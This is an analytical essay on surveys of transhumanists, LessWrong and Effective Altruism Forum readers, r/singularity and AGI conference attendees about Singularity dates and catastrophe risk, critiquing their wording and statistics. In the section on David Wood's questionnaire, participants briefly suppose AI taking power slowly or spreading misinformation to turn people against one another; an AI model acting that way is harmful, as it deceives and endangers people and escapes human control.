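Members could agree with the statement only if they expected new technology to cause sudden, cataclysmic, worldwide change by 2040. The statement does not mention machine intelligence, so a member who expected an engineered plague and no Singularity could agree. Members who expected a radically different future still had to disagree if they doubted any one of these conditions.

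"Cataclysmic" often means destructive, but writers also use it for any violent upheaval, including one they would welcome. Hughes, who ran the survey, used it this way in his 2012 article, which described how early socialist futurists such as H. G. Wells hoped that a "worldwide cataclysmic revolution" would end capitalism and speed up science and medicine. Some of the members who answered his survey probably also read the word as describing something welcome, while others surely read it as Reynolds did, so the published percentage combines the two groups.

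Applying the statement to a few specific expectations shows how badly it sorts people. The IEET, a technoprogressive institute, repeated the statement in 2013 but changed its date to 2050, which changes some of the answers.

| What the person expects | "By 2040" | "By 2050" |
|---|---|---|
| A welcome Singularity around 2045 (Kurzweil) | No, because of the date | Yes, if the word means a sudden break |
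| A posthuman transition in stages around mid-century (More) | No, because it is gradual | No, because it is gradual |
| Friendly superhuman AI in 2035 | Yes, if the word means a sudden break | The same |
| Hostile superhuman AI in 2035 | Yes | Yes |
| An engineered plague in 2035 and no Singularity | Yes | Yes |

The best-known advocate of the Singularity would have counted as a sceptic in 2007. On Reynolds's reading of the word, so would anyone who expected superhuman AI soon and thought it would be wonderful. Because the statement combines speed and harm, it cannot measure either when members expected a Singularity or whether they feared one.

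This also weakens the claim in Hughes's article that only a minority of transhumanists expected the Singularity by 2050. He cites the 2007 survey as evidence. If he was relying on this question, his evidence concerned a date ten years earlier and an upheaval that need not have involved machine intelligence. The claim may well be true, but the finding that almost a third expected such an upheaval by 2040 does not establish it.

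Reynolds also concluded that most members foresaw serious conflict between enhanced and unenhanced people, because only 46% agreed that humans and posthumans would be able to coexist in one society and polity. He compared this with the bioethicist George Annas's warning that each side might kill the other in a "genetic genocide". However, Reynolds reports only the share who agreed, and the rest may include undecided members. Hughes's tables for the earlier surveys show that at least one question allowed "don't know" as an answer. If a fifth of members were undecided about coexistence, only 34% denied it. Even those who denied it need not have expected war, because posthumans might leave for space or set up their own states.

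The two answers also cannot be added together to count pessimists. About a third of members expected an upheaval and 54% did not affirm coexistence, but without each member's answers to both questions, the overlap could be anything from nobody to the entire third.

Reynolds's title accuses transhumanists of nihilism for promoting technologies they expect to do harm. But a member who thinks dangerous technologies are coming anyway has a good reason to join an organisation that wants to plan for them, as the WTA did in its founding declaration. Reynolds acknowledged that it was unclear how far the respondents had thought through what their answers implied.

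### Who supported singularitarianism

The IEET survey of 2013 is more useful because it asked respondents what they thought of singularitarianism as well as whether they expected an upheaval. More than 400 IEET readers responded, and 48% of them called themselves technoprogressives. Almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism at least to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and about a third supported neither. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reported that 52% of those who supported singularitarianism expected an "abrupt, cataclysmic" change by 2050, compared with 31% of everyone else.

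The 21-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since with about 200 people in each group the margin of error on the difference is about ten points either way. Hughes found that this statement was more closely tied to support for singularitarianism than any other in the survey. Yet 48% of the supporters did not agree with it, and he admitted that it was unclear what they meant by the Singularity. Some may have expected it after 2050, others may have expected it to be gentle, and a few may just have liked the people and the ideas.

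The two percentages also give an estimate for the whole sample. Suppose that 47% of respondents supported singularitarianism:

0.47 × 52% + 0.53 × 31% ≈ 41%

Of those 41 points, about 24 come from supporters of singularitarianism and 16 from the rest (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). So roughly two in five of the people who expected a technological upheaval by mid-century did not support singularitarianism. Anyone who studies expectations by looking only at self-described singularitarians will miss this group.

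The difference between this 41% and the "almost a third" of 2007 does not show that transhumanists were growing more expectant. The 2007 statement had a 33-year horizon and the 2013 statement a 37-year one. The WTA had also surveyed its members, whereas the IEET surveyed whichever of its readers chose to reply, including some who did not support transhumanism.

About a third of the transhumanists in the sample were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism, but some of them may still have thought the Singularity likely. Hughes says that many transhumanists dismiss singularitarianism as a religious belief, and a person can dislike a movement's tone while agreeing with its forecasts. Indifference is even harder to interpret, because it could come from doubt or from lack of interest in a subject the person has never considered. Hughes also points out that supporters do not necessarily think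 the Singularity would be good, since some singularitarians are certain that every version except the one they prefer would be disastrous. The question about singularitarianism therefore does not show whether respondents expected a good outcome. The question about upheaval does cover the outcome, but combines it with speed.

Political views were less closely tied to these answers than the movement's quarrels would suggest. Hughes found that 40% of technoprogressives were indifferent or opposed to singularitarianism, which implies that most supported it to some extent, even though their leading writers criticised it. Among radical leftists, 58% supported it, compared with 45% of everyone else. He suggested that the revolutionary left has long been drawn to the idea of a sudden break that brings a new social order. However, the leftists who were not transhumanists were all indifferent or opposed.

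Every group in the IEET's audience wanted the institute to give more priority to reducing the risk of global catastrophes, a survey result that does not depend on the word "cataclysmic". These risks include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and wanting to prevent a catastrophe is different from expecting one. Still, the result is evidence against the view that transhumanists assume technology will turn out well without intervention.

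### Choosing one future

In July 2012 the writer Hank Pellissier ran a larger poll for Terasem Movement Inc., an organisation that promotes storing people's minds digitally so that they can live on. It had 49 questions, was online for nine days and attracted 818 respondents. One question asked what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years, and Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, gave these results:

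| Prediction | Share |
|---|---|
| Accelerating progress, then the Singularity | 56.5% |
| Humans will progress slowly | 25.8% |
| Expansion through the solar system in 100 years | 13.3% |
| Extinction in 100 years | 2.8% |
| Expansion through the galaxy in 50 years | 1.0% |
| Extinction in 50 years | 0.9% |

A majority (56.5%) chose the Singularity, and only 3.7%, or about thirty people, chose extinction. But each person could pick only one answer, and the answers do not exclude one another. A Singularity might lead people to spread through the solar system, or it might kill them. Someone who expected a superhuman AI to wipe out humanity in 2060 could reasonably have chosen either "Singularity" or "extinction in 50 years". So the 56.5% includes an unknown number of people who expected a Singularity and dreaded it, and the remaining 43.5% may include people who expected one but cared more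 about where it would lead.

A question like this also doesn't measure how likely respondents think each future is. If a hundred people all gave a 40% chance to a Singularity that goes well, 35% to extinction and 25% to slow progress, they would all pick the Singularity. The poll would then show 0% expecting extinction, even though every respondent gave it a 35% chance. The 3.7% is the share of respondents who chose extinction as the best single answer, so it doesn't measure how dangerous transhumanists thought the future was.

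The options also left out fast progress without a Singularity and a collapse that stopped short of extinction. Respondents who expected fast progress on Earth and had no interest in space had only the Singularity to choose, and probably chose it even if the word meant little to them.

Pellissier asked separately when the Singularity would arrive. He published those answers in the third of his five reports but not in his final summary, so the 56.5% cannot be matched to a particular decade. The wording "next 50–100 years" allows dates up to 2112.

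The respondents had found the poll mainly through the social media accounts of people already active in the movement. David Orban told his 2,798 Facebook friends, 3,480 Twitter followers and 5,732 Google+ contacts about it, and Alex Lightman told 5,000 Facebook friends and 3,500 subscribers. These lists total 20,510 contacts, but many people must have been on more than one. The transhumanist magazine *h+* also featured the survey, and the IEET ran an announcement. Nobody knows how many different people saw the invitation, so the response rate cannot be calculated. In the first report, on the IEET website, Pellissier described all the respondents as self-defined transhumanists, which means that no organisation had checked whether they were members.

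Recruitment of this kind favours the followers of whoever shares the link, and a 49-question survey favours people keen enough to finish it. Both probably raised the share who chose the Singularity, though the size of the effect can't be determined. Amara Angelica, the editor of KurzweilAI.net, refused to post the link because of concerns about privacy and the survey's methods. Her refusal may have lowered the share, since her readers were presumably more likely than most to expect a Singularity. Many of Kurzweil's admirers took part anyway, as 38.8% of respondents named him as one of the transhumanists they most admired, second only to the physicist Stephen Hawking.

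The Terasem respondents closely resembled the WTA's 2007 members in sex and politics. About 90% of each group were men. Liberals, socialists and Marxists made up 54% of the Terasem sample and libertarians 27%, close to the two-to-one ratio that Hughes had found. The resemblance suggests that much of the difference between "almost a third" and 56.5% comes from the questions. The WTA's question set a deadline of 2040 and used an alarming word, while Pellissier's allowed up to a century and presented the Singularity as the natural result of progress. The samples may still have differed in other ways, such as age. More than half of the Terasem respondents were under thirty, but Reynolds does not give the WTA members' ages.

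A self-selected sample of enthusiasts cannot establish an expert consensus, whatever its size, but some readers overinterpreted the Terasem poll's results. One of them, Brent Allsop, called it "a very powerful expert consensus" on how people ought to live. Allsop later managed a survey with a known population. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *2013 Member Survey Results Summary* (2014) reports that 96 of the association's 379 members, or 25%, took part. Readers can therefore see how many members did not respond, but the Terasem poll has no comparable figure.

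The Mormon group also shows why no single organisation should be taken to represent the whole movement. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) reported that 77% of members identified as theists in its 2010 survey. Its 2013 questionnaire covered politics, the nature of God, the problem of evil and consciousness. Two-thirds of the WTA's respondents in 2007 were atheists, agnostics or otherwise non-theistic, and more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. Members of the two organisations could hope for the same technologies but have quite different reasons for expecting the future to turn out well.

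### Certainty and survival

The IEET also ran short polls on its website. For a few days, one of them seemed to show that transhumanists were far more sceptical than their reputation suggested. In September 2009 the institute asked readers to judge a list of bold predictions. Treder (2009) reported in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* that only 6% agreed that "a technological singularity is certain to occur before the middle of this century". About one in ten accepted that the first person to live a thousand years had already been born, and fewer still accepted that uploading was bound to happen or that some people already in cryonic storage would be revived. Treder was pleased, because he thought the result showed that readers shared the institute's doubts about the fantastic claims of a few vocal transhumanists.

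Then a reader, Andrew Sisk, told him that he had misread the data, and Treder added a correction to the top of his article. The software had not counted the percentage of readers who agreed with each statement. It had counted each statement's share of all the agreement that readers expressed. The difference matters a great deal. If *s* is a statement's share of all the ticks and *k* is the average number of statements that a reader ticked, then

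share of readers who agreed = *s* × *k*

With *s* at 6%, the true figure is 6% if each reader ticked one statement and 30% if each ticked five. Treder did not report *k*, so the poll shows only that some other statements were more popular, not that readers rejected the Singularity.

The wording would have made the answers hard to interpret even if the software had worked as Treder supposed. He acknowledged that many of the statements deliberately exaggerated certainty. A reader who put the chance of a Singularity by 2050 at 90% should have refused to call it "certain", as should a reader who put it at 1%, so their answers would have looked the same. *On Being a Skeptical Transhumanist* (Treder, 2009) also introduced the poll by asking whether readers agreed with the statements but finished by asking which they thought most likely, and a reader could pick the most likely statement without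 believing any of them.

Polls the following year show little sign of general caution. IEET's *Tech Pace Fast, Opposition Uncertain* (2010) reported that an overwhelming majority of readers expected emerging technologies to keep developing rapidly for the next two decades, but readers were divided on how strongly the public would oppose human enhancement. A July poll asked whether readers expected to be alive in 2100. IEET (2010) found that 40% expected radical life extension to keep them alive, 12% expected to live on as uploads and 5% planned on cryonic preservation and revival, a total of 57%. Another 10% believed in a spirit world, and 28% said they would be dead.

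A reader who was thirty in 2010 would be 120 in 2100. Expecting to be alive then is a confident prediction about both timing and outcome, because the technology has to arrive within the reader's lifetime and humanity has to survive until then. But the prediction is about medicine and uploading, and a person could expect biologists to cure ageing without having an opinion on when machines would surpass people.

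In a further poll, run by the IEET in 2011, 68% of readers under 35 expected to live for centuries, to be revived after freezing or to be uploaded. Among older readers the figure was 48%, and a majority expected to die within a normal lifespan. Marcy Darnovsky, a colleague of Reynolds, quoted these results in *Immortality in Our Lifetime?* (2011) and saw in them the "selection bias and collective delusion" of her title. The charge of selection bias is certainly fair, since this was an open poll on a website that publishes articles about life extension.

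The age gap also bears on the Maes–Garreau law. If people simply chose dates that would save them, readers of sixty should have been as hopeful as readers of twenty, but the older readers were less hopeful. This would make sense if people of all ages had roughly the same date in mind and the older ones could see that they would miss it. The IEET offered a similar explanation when it introduced the poll. Still, 48% of readers over 35 expected to escape death, so wishful thinking may have played some part.

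### Asking about the date and the danger separately

David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, has since written a questionnaire that avoids the main fault of the WTA's. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* asks about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in one question and about catastrophe in the next. Wood defines AGI as a system that reasons at least as well as humans in every domain that interests people and is at least as good as people at finding ways to improve itself without help. Good's intelligence explosion starts from that second condition, so a date for Wood's AGI is also a date at which such an explosion could begin.

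The timing question asks for the date by which AGI is 50% likely to exist, assuming that no global disaster prevents its development. This wording avoids the ambiguity of a conditional median, but the answer options leave gaps. They run from "already here" through 3, 7, 15, 30 and 50 years, then jump to "beyond 2200", "beyond 2300" and "never". No option fits a person who expects AGI in 2120, or one who gives a 40% chance that AGI will ever exist, for whom "never" is the closest answer but a misleading one. A participant suggested also asking for the 20% and 80% dates, which would show how unsure people are.

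Wood measures danger by asking how likely an incident involving AI is to cause the rapid deaths of at least a billion people within ten years of AGI's creation. The answers range from "over 90%" to "absolutely zero", and are separate from the dates. The question is headed "Catastrophic or Beneficial?" but covers only catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to take power slowly and without bloodshed would give a low probability and still be dismayed by the future.

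Participants also disagreed about what the question covered. William Marshall thought that AI would probably not cause the deaths directly and that wars and social upheaval after economic disruption were more likely causes. Another participant, Simon, considered a case in which AI spreads misinformation to turn people against one another, but left it out of his estimate of 1% because he held the people responsible. If Marshall counted such indirect deaths, he and Simon could expect the same events and still give very different probabilities.

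The comments that Wood published cover most of the positions in the wider debate. One anonymous participant thought AGI could arrive in as little as two years if the next large language model crossed the necessary threshold. Chris Gledhill expected progress to stall as AI systems trained on text written by other AI systems. Tony Czarnecki thought that an AGI beyond human control and without human values would almost certainly lead to extinction. Tim Pendry called the idea of a billion deaths in ten years "excessively alarmist". A participant called Neil thought the danger lay in halting progress, because an AGI that arrived after a long pause would be at full strength before people had learned from weaker systems.

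These comments should not be counted as votes, because Wood chose them for their quality and states that the exercise is "not an opinion poll". He was running a Delphi survey, in which participants see one another's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. The results feed into a study by the Millennium Project, a futures research network. Changes of mind between rounds would be evidence about which arguments persuade people. The totals would be weak evidence of what transhumanists as a group believe, because the invitation was open to anyone who thought they had good insights to share.

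BGI Nexus, a project of the SingularityNET Foundation, which works towards AGI that benefits everyone, has its own survey on AI ethics and safety. The survey asks people about their hopes and concerns for AI, but not how likely they think these are or when they expect AGI to arrive. The answers could show what respondents worry about, but a person might list extinction as a concern whether they think its probability is 1% or 90%.

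Neither questionnaire is a successor to the WTA's surveys, which went to the members of one organisation. The IEET polled its readers again in 2017. *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (Hughes, 2017) reports that the share who called themselves technoprogressives had risen to 54%, but that figure describes their politics. It is unclear whether Humanity+ or the U.S. Transhumanist Party has asked its members anything comparable in recent years. The figures from 2007, 2012 and 2013 predate the language models that led many other people to revise their forecasts, so they cannot show whether transhumanists have revised theirs.

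## Polls on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and r/singularity

The WTA and the IEET changed their questions so much from one survey to the next that their results cannot show a trend. LessWrong's surveys come closer to showing one. In spring 2009, soon after the site opened, Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote there as Yvain, asked its readers what year they expected the Singularity. He asked again in 2011, 2012, 2013 and 2014, and asked about catastrophe separately. Like the transhumanists, the respondents were mostly men, at about nine in ten. Their median age in 2011 was 25.

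The 2023 figures in this table come from *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a late 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that compared its own results with LessWrong's.

| Survey | People who took it | What they dated | Median year | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | Singularity, unclear how to count "never" | 2067 | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | Singularity, unclear how to count "never" | 2080 | 2050 to 2150 |
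| 2012 | 1,195 | Singularity, assuming it happens | – | – |
| 2013 | 1,636 | Singularity, assuming it happens | 2089 | 2060 to 2150 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | Singularity, assuming it happens | 2090 | 2060 to 2150 |
| 2023 | – | Singularity | 2040 | – |
| 2023 | – | AGI | 2030 | – |

From 2012 Alexander asked explicitly for the conditional median, after readers complained that the previous question could mean either that or the year when the total probability reaches 50%.

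This should have made the dates earlier, because a conditional median is never later than an unconditional one. Instead the median rose from 2080 to 2089. Perhaps readers had grown more cautious, but the survey was also reaching different people. Only 40% of the 2013 respondents said they had taken the previous survey, and about a quarter had found the forum through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which does not necessarily attract people who expect superhuman AI. The earlier rise from 2067 to 2080 may be partly chance. With about 130 answers in 2009, the median is accurate only to within about nine percentiles either way, which can cover a decade or more when opinions are as widely spread as they were in 2011.

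Between 2014 and 2023, the median date for the Singularity moved fifty years earlier, and the expected wait shrank from 76 years to 17. Wording cannot explain a change this large, since the 2014 question already asked for the earlier of the two possible medians. Turnover could explain some of it, if people who expected AI soon joined the forum and others left. Even so, three-quarters of those who gave a year in 2014 named 2060 or later, so the median answer in 2023 would have been among the earliest quarter of answers in 2014. These two surveys do not show when in that period the change happened.

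The early results are also consistent with Hughes's claim that only a minority of transhumanists expected the Singularity by 2050. Even on Yudkowsky's forum, only about a quarter of the people who gave a date in 2011 chose 2050 or earlier.

Some sceptics are missing from these medians. In 2013, 1,502 people gave a probability of catastrophe but only 1,195 gave a year for the Singularity, so at least 307 answered the first question and skipped the second. If all 307 thought the Singularity would never happen, counting them as later than any date would move the median to about the 63rd percentile of the years given, which is between 2089 and 2150. Many probably skipped the question for other reasons, so the real correction is smaller.

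The 2011 survey also allows a test of the Maes–Garreau law on dates for the Singularity itself rather than for human-level AI. A reader of the median age, 25, would be 94 in 2080. One reader calculated in the comments that the typical respondent would die about 19 years before the Singularity. A few may have been counting on medicine to keep them alive until then. However, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that anyone then living would reach 1,000, so confidence in life extension was not widespread.

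### Averages that a few answers ruined

The mean answer in 2009 was the year 9,899. Alexander blamed this on one person who had answered 100,000 AD, and recommended the median instead. He was right to prefer the median, but that one answer does not explain the mean.

Suppose that *N* people gave a year, that one of them said 100,000, and that the others averaged 2100. The mean is then

2100 + 97,900/*N*

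If all 166 respondents answered, the single extreme answer raises the mean by only 590 years, to 2690. Fewer may have answered. In the same survey, 114 people had an opinion on whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right about the Singularity, and with that many answers the mean would be about 2959. A mean of 9,899 would require between 12 and 13 answers, and it is hard to believe that so few readers of this forum would name a year.

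There must have been more than one extreme answer, or a larger one. With 114 respondents, it would take about nine answers of 100,000 to raise the mean that much. A single answer of one million would produce the same mean if 128 people had replied, which is plausible. Alexander may have dropped a zero when he wrote up the results, though other combinations of answers also fit. The median of 2067 would be nearly the same in any of these cases.

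The same problem pushed the mean to the year 167 billion in 2013. Alexander and his co-organiser Ozy complained of people who had filled the answer box with nines. The published figures suggest that there were two of them. If two of the 1,195 respondents had each typed fourteen nines, the mean would be about 1.67 × 10¹¹ and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, about 4.09 × 10¹², which match the published values. After the organisers removed the impossible answers, the mean fell to 2150, while the median fell only from 2090 to 2089.

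Extreme answers also weakened a test for anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to drift towards a number they have just seen. In 2011 some readers suspected that a question about surviving until 2100 had pulled their dates for the Singularity towards that year. Alexander had reversed the order of the questions after 104 replies, and he found no significant difference between the earlier and later replies. But he used a t-test, which compares means, and he had already called the mean useless because some people had given years extremely far in the future. A comparison of medians could have detected a shift that the t-test would miss.

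### Catastrophe before 2100

Alexander asked how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people, and which kind of catastrophe was most likely to kill that many.

| Survey | Median chance of avoiding it | Middle half of answers | Share who most feared an engineered pandemic | Share who most feared AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 80% | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 80% | 50% to 90% | 17.8% | 16.5% |
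| 2012 | 80% | 55% to 90% | 23.0% | 13.5% |
| 2013 | 80% | 60% to 95% | 22.8% | 14.2% |
| 2014 | 80% | 55% to 90% | 20.6% | 16.2% |

In all five surveys, the median respondent put the chance of a disaster far worse than any in recorded history at 20%, even though the expected date of the Singularity moved more than twenty years later. In 2011, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

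Engineered pandemics are the most common fear every time they appear in the table. Together with natural pandemics, they total 26% to 32%, roughly twice the share for AI. In 2012 and 2013, environmental collapse also ranked above AI. One reader thought in 2011 that the results looked bad for the Singularity Institute, since 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of Yudkowsky's long series of essays but only 16.5% considered AI the greatest danger. Another replied that if the other 83.5% had chosen AI, critics would have called it groupthink.

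Because the questions only covered the years before 2100, the results are a poor measure of how much readers feared AI. In 2013 and 2014, more than a quarter of respondents who gave a date for the Singularity put it in 2150 or later. Someone who expects superhuman AI in 2150 and is certain it will kill everyone should still give humanity a good chance of reaching 2100 and choose a pandemic as the most likely catastrophe before then, just as someone who thinks AI is harmless would.

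The threshold is also limited because it counts only deaths. One reader objected that humanity might recover from a disaster that killed 95% of people, while one that killed 5% might permanently end any prospect of settling space. Only the second would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, which covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

A question in the 2014 survey suggests that concern about AI was wider than the table implies. Alexander asked readers to rate their agreement with MIRI's mission from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.9. Their average rating of the institute's effectiveness was lower, at 3.2.

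The organisers seem to have misread how this concern was connected with expectations of catastrophe. They reported a correlation of −0.174 between agreement with MIRI's mission and a variable called "Global Catastrophic Risk", and found it odd that people who shared MIRI's outlook believed less in catastrophe. But the variable's values show that it records the chance of *avoiding* a catastrophe. Its mean was 72% in 2014, close to the 68% and 71% given in the 2011 and 2012 write-ups, which describe it correctly. If it recorded the chance of a catastrophe, the typical reader's estimate of the danger would have risen from 20% to 80% in a year without anybody noticing.

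With the label corrected, the oddity disappears, because MIRI's supporters on LessWrong thought catastrophe slightly more likely. So did people who expected drugs to extend life to a thousand years (the correlation was −0.132). Both relationships are weak, and support for MIRI accounts for about 3% of the variation in answers. But they count against the idea that people who hope for radical life extension tend to be complacent about disaster.

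### Quick polls on the Effective Altruism Forum

*Quick Polls on AI Timelines* asked effective altruists for three dates. The first was the year by which AI will be able to do the intellectual tasks that human experts currently do, which the post treated as AGI. The second was the year of the Singularity, which voters could take to mean either a point beyond which nobody can predict the future or explosive economic growth. The third was the year when the world will "get crazy", which voters could define for themselves, though the post suggested examples such as unemployment above 20% in most countries or economic growth above 10% a year.

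| Event | Effective Altruism Forum, late 2025 | LessWrong, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2035 | 2030 |
| Singularity | 2038.5 | 2040 |
| The world gets "crazy" | 2035 | – |

The commentary on the results gives these medians but not the number of votes. Voters chose from 21 positions, from 2026 to "later" and "never". The scale had nothing between 2037 and 2040, so a median of 2038.5 means that half of the voters chose 2037 or earlier and half chose 2040 or later. The post estimates that the median for AGI would have been about 2034 with finer steps.

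LessWrong's readers expected AGI sooner than the effective altruists did but the Singularity later. They put ten years between the two events, compared with the effective altruists' three and a half. The difference could reflect a real disagreement about how quickly AGI would transform the world, or it could come from the loose definition of the Singularity. One voter took the term to mean doubling physical resources every year or less, and allowed extra years after AGI for robotics and molecular manufacturing. Someone who used Good's definition would have had no such reason to expect a delay. The polls were also more than two years apart, and both groups may have changed their minds in that time.

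The votes on the "crazy" year show how misleading it can be to subtract one median from another. The medians suggest that voters expected the world to get crazy about a year after AGI, but the post matched each person's votes and found a gap of about three years. An example with three voters shows how this can happen:

| Voter | AGI | "Crazy" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years |
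| Second | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |
| Third | 2060 | 2063 | 3 years |
| Median | 2034 | 2035 | 3 years |

The medians are one year apart, although the typical voter expects a gap of three years. Likewise, the gap between each community's median dates for AGI and the Singularity may differ from the gap its typical member expects.

About 15% of the voters expected AGI by 2030. According to the post, people working on AI were probably more likely to vote and probably expected AGI earlier than other effective altruists did. This could make the poll's figure much higher than the figure for the whole movement. Suppose that AI workers cast half of the votes, and that 25% of them expected AGI by 2030, compared with 5% of everyone else. The poll would then show 15%, but if AI workers were only a fifth of the movement, the figure for the whole movement would be 9%. Correcting for this would require knowing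 who voted.

The poll also didn't suit people who had no date to give. One commenter put the chance of AGI by 2035 at well under one in 10,000, but could not name a median year. He drew two random numbers between 1 and 275, which gave him the years 2158 and 2083, and said he had no way to choose between them. He thought nobody could forecast a scientific discovery without already knowing what it would be. He pointed out that the well-known AI researchers Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Jeff Hawkins were each confident in their own plan for reaching AGI, and that the four plans were completely different.

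If nobody can foresee discoveries, wide uncertainty is reasonable, but nobody can be 99.99% sure that one will not arrive within ten years. He had other reasons for his confidence, chiefly that larger versions of present neural networks would not be enough and that the missing theory would take a long time to find. Those who gave early dates would dispute the first claim, but a median does not show either side's reasons.

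### People who work on AI risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed researchers about the danger from AI without asking about dates. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. They came from MIRI, OpenAI, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He also invited people from DeepMind, but nobody gave it as an affiliation.

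Both questions were about the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". One concerned losses from too little technical research on AI safety, and the median answer was 20%. The other concerned losses because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Here the median was 30% and the mean about 40%. Individual answers ranged from 2% to 96%, and much of the variation followed the organisations:

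| Affiliation | Mean answer to the second question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named organisations except MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| None given | 45% | 35% |

Only five people said they worked at MIRI, but without them the overall mean would fall from about 40% to about 35%. At the Future of Humanity Institute, at least four people put both probabilities at about 10%. These two organisations had done more than any others to spread the idea that superhuman AI might destroy humanity, so their staff had probably read much of the same literature, yet they still disagreed by a factor of about seven. The survey cannot show whether researchers chose their employers because of views they already held or colleagues influenced one another.

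Bensinger, a researcher at the most pessimistic organisation, had published a forecast that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of this kind of failure above 10%. The closest match in his data was 11 of 19 people, or 58%, so he had overestimated how many researchers elsewhere shared his organisation's concern.

The phrase about the value of the future could also be read in different ways. One respondent explained that his answer of 50% included futures in which people never develop advanced AI and so never gain its benefits. On a narrower reading, he would have said 15%. The distinction matters for comparing these researchers with transhumanists, many of whom would regard permanent stagnation as a terrible loss. Someone can therefore give a high probability on this question because they fear that AI will kill people or that people will have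 to do without it.

The format of a questionnaire can also affect the answers. Another survey from about the same time, with 75 respondents from an overlapping set of organisations, found a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Its definition included deliberate misuse, which should have made the answers higher than Bensinger's. Bensinger noted that it offered fourteen choices below 10% and two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. The samples also differed. One of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey.

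Respondents may also be franker in private. A reader who kept a database of about fifteen published estimates of the risk found Bensinger's survey gave the fourth highest. Bensinger suspected pessimists avoid stating numbers in public because they fear sounding like cranks or causing a panic. Another reader recalled feeling odd giving a probability of about 65% in an earlier survey, because he thought respected colleagues would say 10%. The evidence is mixed, since three earlier anonymous surveys produced lower figures than Bensinger's. But if Bensinger is right, public statements make the danger look smaller than people privately believe, just as they tend to make AI look nearer.

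### The prediction threads on r/singularity

Each new year, members of the Reddit forum r/singularity post predictions in a thread about when AGI, superintelligence and the Singularity will arrive. Some readers of both r/singularity and LessWrong expect superhuman AI within a few years, but optimism about the outcome is more common on r/singularity, where many look forward to AI curing disease and ending compulsory work.

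A count of the dates in an r/singularity prediction thread would not be comparable with LessWrong's medians. Members can read other people's predictions before writing their own, and votes move popular comments to the top, where they may influence later predictions. Members with no particular date in mind have little reason to post. Members are also asked for years, so readers can't tell from a comment like "AGI 2029" whether its author is hopeful or frightened.

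The threads are better evidence than an anonymous survey in one respect, because each prediction has a username and a date. A researcher could follow the same person for several years and see whether their expected year stays the same or moves later as it approaches. Researchers cannot learn this from LessWrong's published medians, because so many respondents changed between surveys.

### How far to trust the crowd

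Alexander included a historical question in each of his early surveys and asked people how confident they were in their answers. In 2009 the median guess for the year Edison patented the light bulb was 1880, the answer Alexander had in mind. In 2011 the mean guess for the publication of Newton's *Principia* was 1687, which was also correct. In 2012 he asked when Thomas Bayes, the clergyman Bayesian statistics is named after, was born. The median guess was 1780, 79 years later than the answer he had in mind.

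Averaging works when people's mistakes are independent, because guesses that are too early cancel those that are too late, but not when everyone makes the same mistake. Alexander suggested that readers placed Bayes too late because they thought of Bayesian statistics as modern. Forecasts of the Singularity are more like the answers about Bayes, since people on one forum read the same essays and look at the same graphs. They can agree closely on a year and all be wrong for the same reason.

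LessWrong's readers take a particular interest in judging their own confidence, but they also did badly at it in 2012. Of those who were about 50% sure they had guessed Bayes's birth year to within twenty years, only 17% were right. Readers had done much better on a question about Newton, where the average confidence was 34% and 42% were right. Good judgement on one question evidently does not guarantee it on another, and nobody can yet check the answers about the Singularity. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus record how their users' earlier predictions turned out, but anonymous forum polls do not.

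## Polls at conferences on general AI

A small group of people who try to build general AI, or go to meetings about it, falls between the transhumanist movement and the wider AI profession. For most of the period covered here, the typical AI researcher worked on a narrow problem such as recognising faces or translating text, and those who wanted a machine with the whole range of human abilities met at their own conferences. They had close ties to transhumanism. Sandberg and Bostrom ran one of the polls below, and the transhumanist magazine *h+* published the results of two others. All of the polls date from before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what the same people believe now.

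### Early polls, 2006 to 2011

In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein, then working with the Singularity Institute, asked one question online: "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" About half of the 888 answers gave a date before 2050. AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* describes the respondents as "friends" of an unspecified kind. Klein did not define human-level intelligence or ask whether surpassing it would be good, and nobody knows how many people saw the question.

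A vote taken a year earlier shows how much the audience matters. In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference to mark fifty years since the workshop that launched the field. The organisers asked the audience when, at the earliest, machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that of 123 people who voted, 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never. "Every aspect" is a stricter standard than Klein's, but that probably does not explain the whole difference; most of the AI@50 audience did not work on general AI.

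The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and two colleagues asked more detailed questions at AGI-09, a conference on general AI in Washington in March 2009. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, report that 21 people took part. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and all but four were doing AI research. They dated several milestones separately:

| Milestone | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
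|---|---|---|---|
| Passing third grade (about age nine) | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
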